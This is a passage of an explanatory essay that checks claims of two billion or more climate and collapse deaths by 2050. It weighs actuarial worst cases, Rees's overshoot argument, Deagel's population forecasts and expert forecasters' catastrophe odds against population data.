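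The caption under the grid reads "not a prediction or central scenario", so these readings are wrong. But Trust and colleagues made the mistake easy. In the main text they rate "Catastrophic to Extreme" impacts by 2050 as likely or highly likely, and they define likely as a chance of 60 to 90 per cent. A reader who looks up "Catastrophic" in the appendix finds two billion deaths. The rating for society adds to the confusion, because the levels it reaches by 2050 include "mass mortality events in impacted areas". They therefore saw a real chance of mass death in some places, but they put no number on it.

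David Armstrong McKay, a geographer at the University of Sussex, checked the claim in climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* in August 2026. One of the report's authors told him that the numbers are not based on any specific scientific analysis and illustrate a hypothetical worst case.

Such a prediction implies death rates far above those observed today. Spratt calculates that if warming reached 2°C around 2040 and two billion people died by then, climate change would have to kill 130 million people a year, twice as many as now die from all causes. Four billion deaths by 2050 would mean about 167 million a year. Heat killed an estimated 546,000 people a year in 2012–21, and climate change did not cause all of those deaths. Warming also kills in other ways, but 167 million is about 300 times the number of heat deaths.

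The date is doubtful too. The campaign 4 Billion Dead says on its *There are no words* page that the world is on track for 3°C of warming by 2050. The world is now about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, so to reach 3°C by then it would have to warm by nearly 0.7°C a decade, about twice the current rate. Katz-Rosene gives about 2.6°C by 2100 as the usual expectation under existing policies, or close to 4°C if the climate is unusually sensitive. Media Lens can point to a 2025 warning from two German scientific societies that 3°C is possible by 2050, but that doesn't make it the expected path.

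### Why the worst cases still deserve study

None of the critics concludes that warming is safe. Armstrong McKay writes that nobody can rule out unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. In the article with the earlier grid, the actuaries defend studying adverse outcomes as "simply good risk management". An insurer that sets money aside for a flood it doesn't expect this year needs to know how bad the flood could be.

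But an insurer also needs to know how likely the flood is. IFoA accepts that a full assessment would estimate the likelihood of each outcome and trace how warming could lead to crop failure, conflict and death. Researchers have found this very difficult. The number of deaths depends on the physical hazard, how many people are exposed, and how well they can protect themselves. Spratt gives the example of the Gulf states, which are already dangerously hot but can afford air conditioning, desalinated water and imported food. Other limits are harder to overcome with money, such as the heat damage to rice that flowers at temperatures above 35°C.

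The closest thing to a calculation is the "1,000-ton rule" of Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt. After reviewing published estimates, they proposed that burning about 1,000 tons of fossil carbon causes one premature death in the future. Burning a trillion tons, which would warm the world by roughly 2°C, would therefore cause a billion deaths, with a range of 300 million to three billion. Spratt scales this up to between 450 million and 4.5 billion deaths at 3°C.

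The top of that range reaches the campaign's number, but the deaths would be spread over a century or more, so a billion of them would average about ten million a year. Many of the victims would have died of something else before the century ended. The rule also assumes that each ton does the same harm at every temperature, so its estimate could be too low if crops or governments fail suddenly at high temperatures. The rule is a reason to take very large death tolls seriously, but it doesn't support a date of 2050.

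Spratt finds almost no credible evidence for two billion deaths at 2°C. He considers billions of deaths at 3°C a reasonable worst case, but suspects they would take centuries, because the sea could take a thousand years to finish rising after that much warming. Several senior scientists have made similar informal guesses. Johan Rockström of the Potsdam Institute said in 2019 that it was difficult to see how a world 4°C warmer could accommodate eight billion people "or maybe even half of that". His former colleague John Schellnhuber suggested that extreme warming could leave room for only one billion. Both are opinions about how many people the planet could support at temperatures well above those expected in 2050.

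Katz-Rosene also doubts that the campaign's message is useful, because people may see no point in acting if they think mass death is already certain. Whether the message motivates people is not evidence for or against the figure.

### Rees's argument for a "population correction"

William Rees, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia, does make a prediction. In the 1990s he and Mathis Wackernagel devised the ecological footprint, which compares what people use with what nature can regenerate. Rees (2023), in *The Human Ecology of Overshoot*, concludes that a major fall in population is inevitable this century. His argument has five steps:

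1. Like other species, humans multiply, use up available resources and spread into new habitats until disease, hunger or competition stops them.
2. Fossil fuels and better public health removed those checks. The population grew from one billion in the early 1800s to eight billion in 2022, and the world economy grew more than a hundredfold.
3. Humanity is now in overshoot, meaning that it uses resources faster than ecosystems can renew them.
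4. No other source can replace fossil energy in time. Fossil fuels supplied 82 per cent of primary energy in 2021, and wind and solar electricity about 2.3 per cent of the energy consumers used.
5. If the world keeps burning fossil fuels, climate change will cause the collapse. If it finds another cheap source of energy, further growth will use up everything else.

The population would then fall to the number of people the damaged Earth can support. Rees cites estimates from 100 million to three billion people and mentions a billion or so survivors, putting a question mark on that figure.

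Rees is right that demographers' projections leave out the environment, but his premises are far too weak to support the word "inevitable". In his introduction he writes only that current trends "may well" lead to such a fall. He doesn't estimate birth or death rates, and the only date he gives is "this century". A correction in 2080 would fit his prediction but not the claim of fewer than two billion people by 2050.

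The first step in Rees's argument fits the last sixty years badly. By his own figures, population growth peaked at 2.2 per cent a year in the early 1960s and is now a little over 0.8 per cent. It fell because women had fewer children, including in rich countries with plenty of food, and not because of famine or disease. Rees knows that growth has slowed and answers that eight billion people are already too many. That may be true, but humans evidently no longer behave like a species that breeds until it runs out of food.

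The fourth step relies on the current share of electricity from wind and solar and overlooks its growth. Rees puts that share at 10 per cent of the world's electricity in 2021 and up to 12 per cent in 2023. At that rate of growth, it would double in less than eight years. This may still be too slow to meet climate targets, but the transition is further along than his phrase "barely started" suggests.

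The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological solutions, criticises the ecological footprint itself in *Correction, Coercion, or Collapse*. People eat roughly as much as they grow, so the method shows farmland in balance, however much forest farmers have cleared for it. Almost all of the measured overshoot comes from carbon emissions, which the method converts into the area of forest needed to absorb them. By this accounting, people could end overshoot by turning every remaining forest into plantations for fuel.

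This is a strong objection to using the footprint to calculate how many people can live on Earth, but it doesn't address the separate evidence on warming, soil or wildlife. The think tank's other main argument is that carrying capacity changes with technology. Feeding one person took six times as much farmland 9,000 years ago as it does today. Past improvement doesn't guarantee more, but it is a reason not to treat any one number as a fixed limit. The essay also warns that campaigns to limit population have often become coercive. That is a good reason to distrust such policies, but it isn't evidence about whether a collapse is coming.

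### Two billion as a recommendation

In a second paper, *Overshoot* (2023), Rees instead proposes about two billion as the right long-run size for humanity, living more equally and within nature's limits. He would get there through education, contraception and smaller families. He cites an unpublished simulation in which every couple in the world has one child, and the population peaks in about 2047 and reaches two billion in 2122. Bradshaw and Brook's harsher one-child scenario gives almost the same date.

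Any recommended size depends on how well people are supposed to live. Rees puts current overshoot at about 75 per cent, meaning that humanity uses 1.75 times what the Earth can renew. Taking that figure at face value, the sustainable population K in billions is

$$K = \frac{8}{1.75 \times s}$$

where 8 is the population when he wrote and s is average consumption per person compared with today's. At today's average, K is 4.6 billion. If everyone consumed twice as much, it would be 2.3 billion, and if everyone consumed half as much, 9.1 billion. Someone who recommends two billion has therefore chosen a fairly comfortable standard of living along with a population. Published estimates of carrying capacity vary enormously, partly for this reason. Rees mentions a range from 50 million to one trillion.

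Two studies from 2026 make similar recommendations, according to Population Connection. Corey Bradshaw and his colleagues estimate that the Earth could maintain at most 2.5 billion people at a comfortable, economically secure standard of living. Keegan and colleagues would like a world of about four billion people by 2200. They compared world population with eight measures of environmental damage from 1970 to 2020. For six, including carbon dioxide emissions and the loss of wildlife, they found that population mattered more than consumption per person.

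That finding is weaker than it sounds, because population, incomes and most kinds of damage all rose over those fifty years, and a correlation can't separate the effects of population and income. Population Connection also describes 9 billion and 11.4 billion people in 2100 as the UN's low- and high-fertility variants, but these are the ends of the UN's 95 per cent interval. The low variant never exceeds 8.95 billion.

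Keegan and colleagues prefer a path with 6.9 billion people in 2100 and 4.1 billion in 2200. They would reach it by meeting women's existing demand for contraception and schooling, with no rise in deaths. Their proposal therefore implies a 2050 population several times larger than two billion. So does Rees's goal, although the goal itself is two billion people.

### Deagel's forecasts for 2025

Deagel, a website about military equipment, used to publish a list of countries with their expected populations in 2025. It showed many Western countries losing most of their people. The list had been online for years before COVID-19, but during the pandemic people shared it as evidence of a plan to kill billions with vaccines. The year 2025 has now passed, so the table can compare the version that circulated in 2020 with the populations in WPP 2024.

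| Country | Deagel's forecast for 2025 (millions) | UN figure for 2025 (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 14.5 | 69.6 | −79% |
| United States | 100 | 347 | −71% |
| Germany | 28.1 | 84.1 | −67% |
| France | 39.1 | 66.7 | −41% |
| India | 1,342 | 1,464 | −8% |
| China | 1,358 | 1,416 | −4% |
| Russia | 141.8 | 144.0 | −2% |

The forecasts were close only where Deagel expected little change. For the four Western countries, assuming no change in population would have been far more accurate. Deagel's forecast for the United Kingdom was off by 79 per cent, about the same error that the two-billion claim attributes to the UN's projection for the world in 2050.

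Deagel's operators never published a method. In a note on the site, they described a collapse of the Western financial system followed by mass emigration and some deaths, and called the forecast a game of numbers. The people missing from these countries' totals therefore included emigrants who would still be alive elsewhere. Deagel also gave India and China a combined 2.7 billion people, so the world would have had well over two billion even if every figure on the list had been right.

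### Forecasters' odds of a global catastrophe

Some researchers ask people directly for the probability of a global catastrophe. The largest exercise of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran in 2022. The institute recruited 80 specialists, most of them experts on the dangers in question, and 89 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests on politics and economics. Participants made their estimates, debated them in teams for months and then revised them.

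The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. It defined extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. These are the median probabilities for the years up to 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from artificial intelligence | 2.1% | 12% |
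| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two-billion claim requires a loss of 76 per cent, which lies between the two definitions. A probability for it should therefore lie somewhere between the last two rows, apart from slower declines that would not meet the five-year rule. The period is also shorter. If the risk were the same every year, a probability p over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 would correspond over the 24 years to 2050 to

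$$p_{24} = 1 - (1-p)^{24/78}$$

This gives 0.3 to 2.9 per cent for the superforecasters and 1.9 to 6.6 per cent for the specialists. The true figure for each group is probably well below the upper limit, since most disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would leave far more than two billion people. But people who fear artificial intelligence often expect the greatest danger in the next few decades, so they would put more of the risk before 2050. These rough results suggest that even the specialists, the more worried group, consider the claim unlikely.

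The same institute later asked about smaller disasters. In 2024, specialists put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045 at 5 per cent, and superforecasters at 1 per cent. In 2025, specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. They thought it would rise to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of them expected that to take years, but a test showed an AI system had already done it. A disaster of either size would leave the world's population at more than eight billion.

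In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5 per cent probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. That estimate can't be converted into a population figure, because people who have lost control of their future may still be alive.

### Why specialists and superforecasters disagree

The specialists gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for each cause in the table, and the gap was widest for AI. Months of discussion hardly narrowed it. Each side can explain why the other might be wrong. People who already worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it, so a panel of specialists will contain few who think it trivial. Superforecasters are used to questions about the next year or two, where the best guess is usually that things will go on as before. That assumption may fail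 for a technology without precedent.

In 2025 the institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions. Both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and this happened in July 2025. This is some reason to distrust the low estimates of AI risk, but faster progress does not necessarily mean a higher chance of mass death. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was also unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so the results could not show which group to believe about catastrophe.

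Waiting for the outcome would not settle it either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 10 per cent. If no catastrophe happens, an outcome to which they gave 99 and 90 per cent, the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.1. It would take about 24 such periods without a catastrophe, nearly 1,900 years, to favour the first forecaster by ten to one. If the catastrophe does happen, the evidence immediately favours the second by ten to one, but few people may be left.

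Estimates also depend on how researchers word the question. When the institute asked members of the public for odds and showed them examples of very rare events, their estimates of extinction risk were lower by a factor of thousands or more. Most people have no practice in telling a chance of one in a hundred from one in a million. Specialists probably do better, but their numbers are still judgements that nobody has been able to test against a record of similar events.

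### Questions to ask about any such figure

New numbers of this kind appear all the time. Under Armstrong McKay's fact-check, a commenter named Nigel described work he has done for nearly five years with Peter Newman of Curtin University in Australia. They expect hunger to reduce the population from 8.5 billion to about 5 billion by 2200, with deaths peaking in the 2050s and 2060s. A reader could ask several things about it:

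1. **Does the number count deaths or survivors?** Five billion here is the number of survivors, and the fall is 3.5 billion. Someone who repeated it as "five billion dead" would change it completely.
2. **When is it supposed to happen?** The fall would take about 174 years.
3. **What would it require each year?** A fall of 3.5 billion over that period means that deaths would exceed births by 20 million a year on average. Births now exceed deaths by 69 million, so the change would be large, though Europe already has more deaths than births.
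4. **Can anyone repeat the calculation?** Nigel says that their papers have not yet got through peer review, and the comment doesn't explain the method.
5. **Is it a forecast, a worst case or a goal?** He presents it as the path the world seems to be on, so it is a forecast.
6. **What would prove it wrong, and how soon?** Nigel says that undernourishment linked to climate change has already killed ten million people in Africa and parts of Asia. Researchers could check that figure now, long before 2200.

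The forecast may be wrong, and Armstrong McKay replied that he was not yet persuaded that deaths on that scale were likely. But it includes a date, a direction and a claim about the present that others can test. If it is right, more than five billion people will still be alive in 2050.
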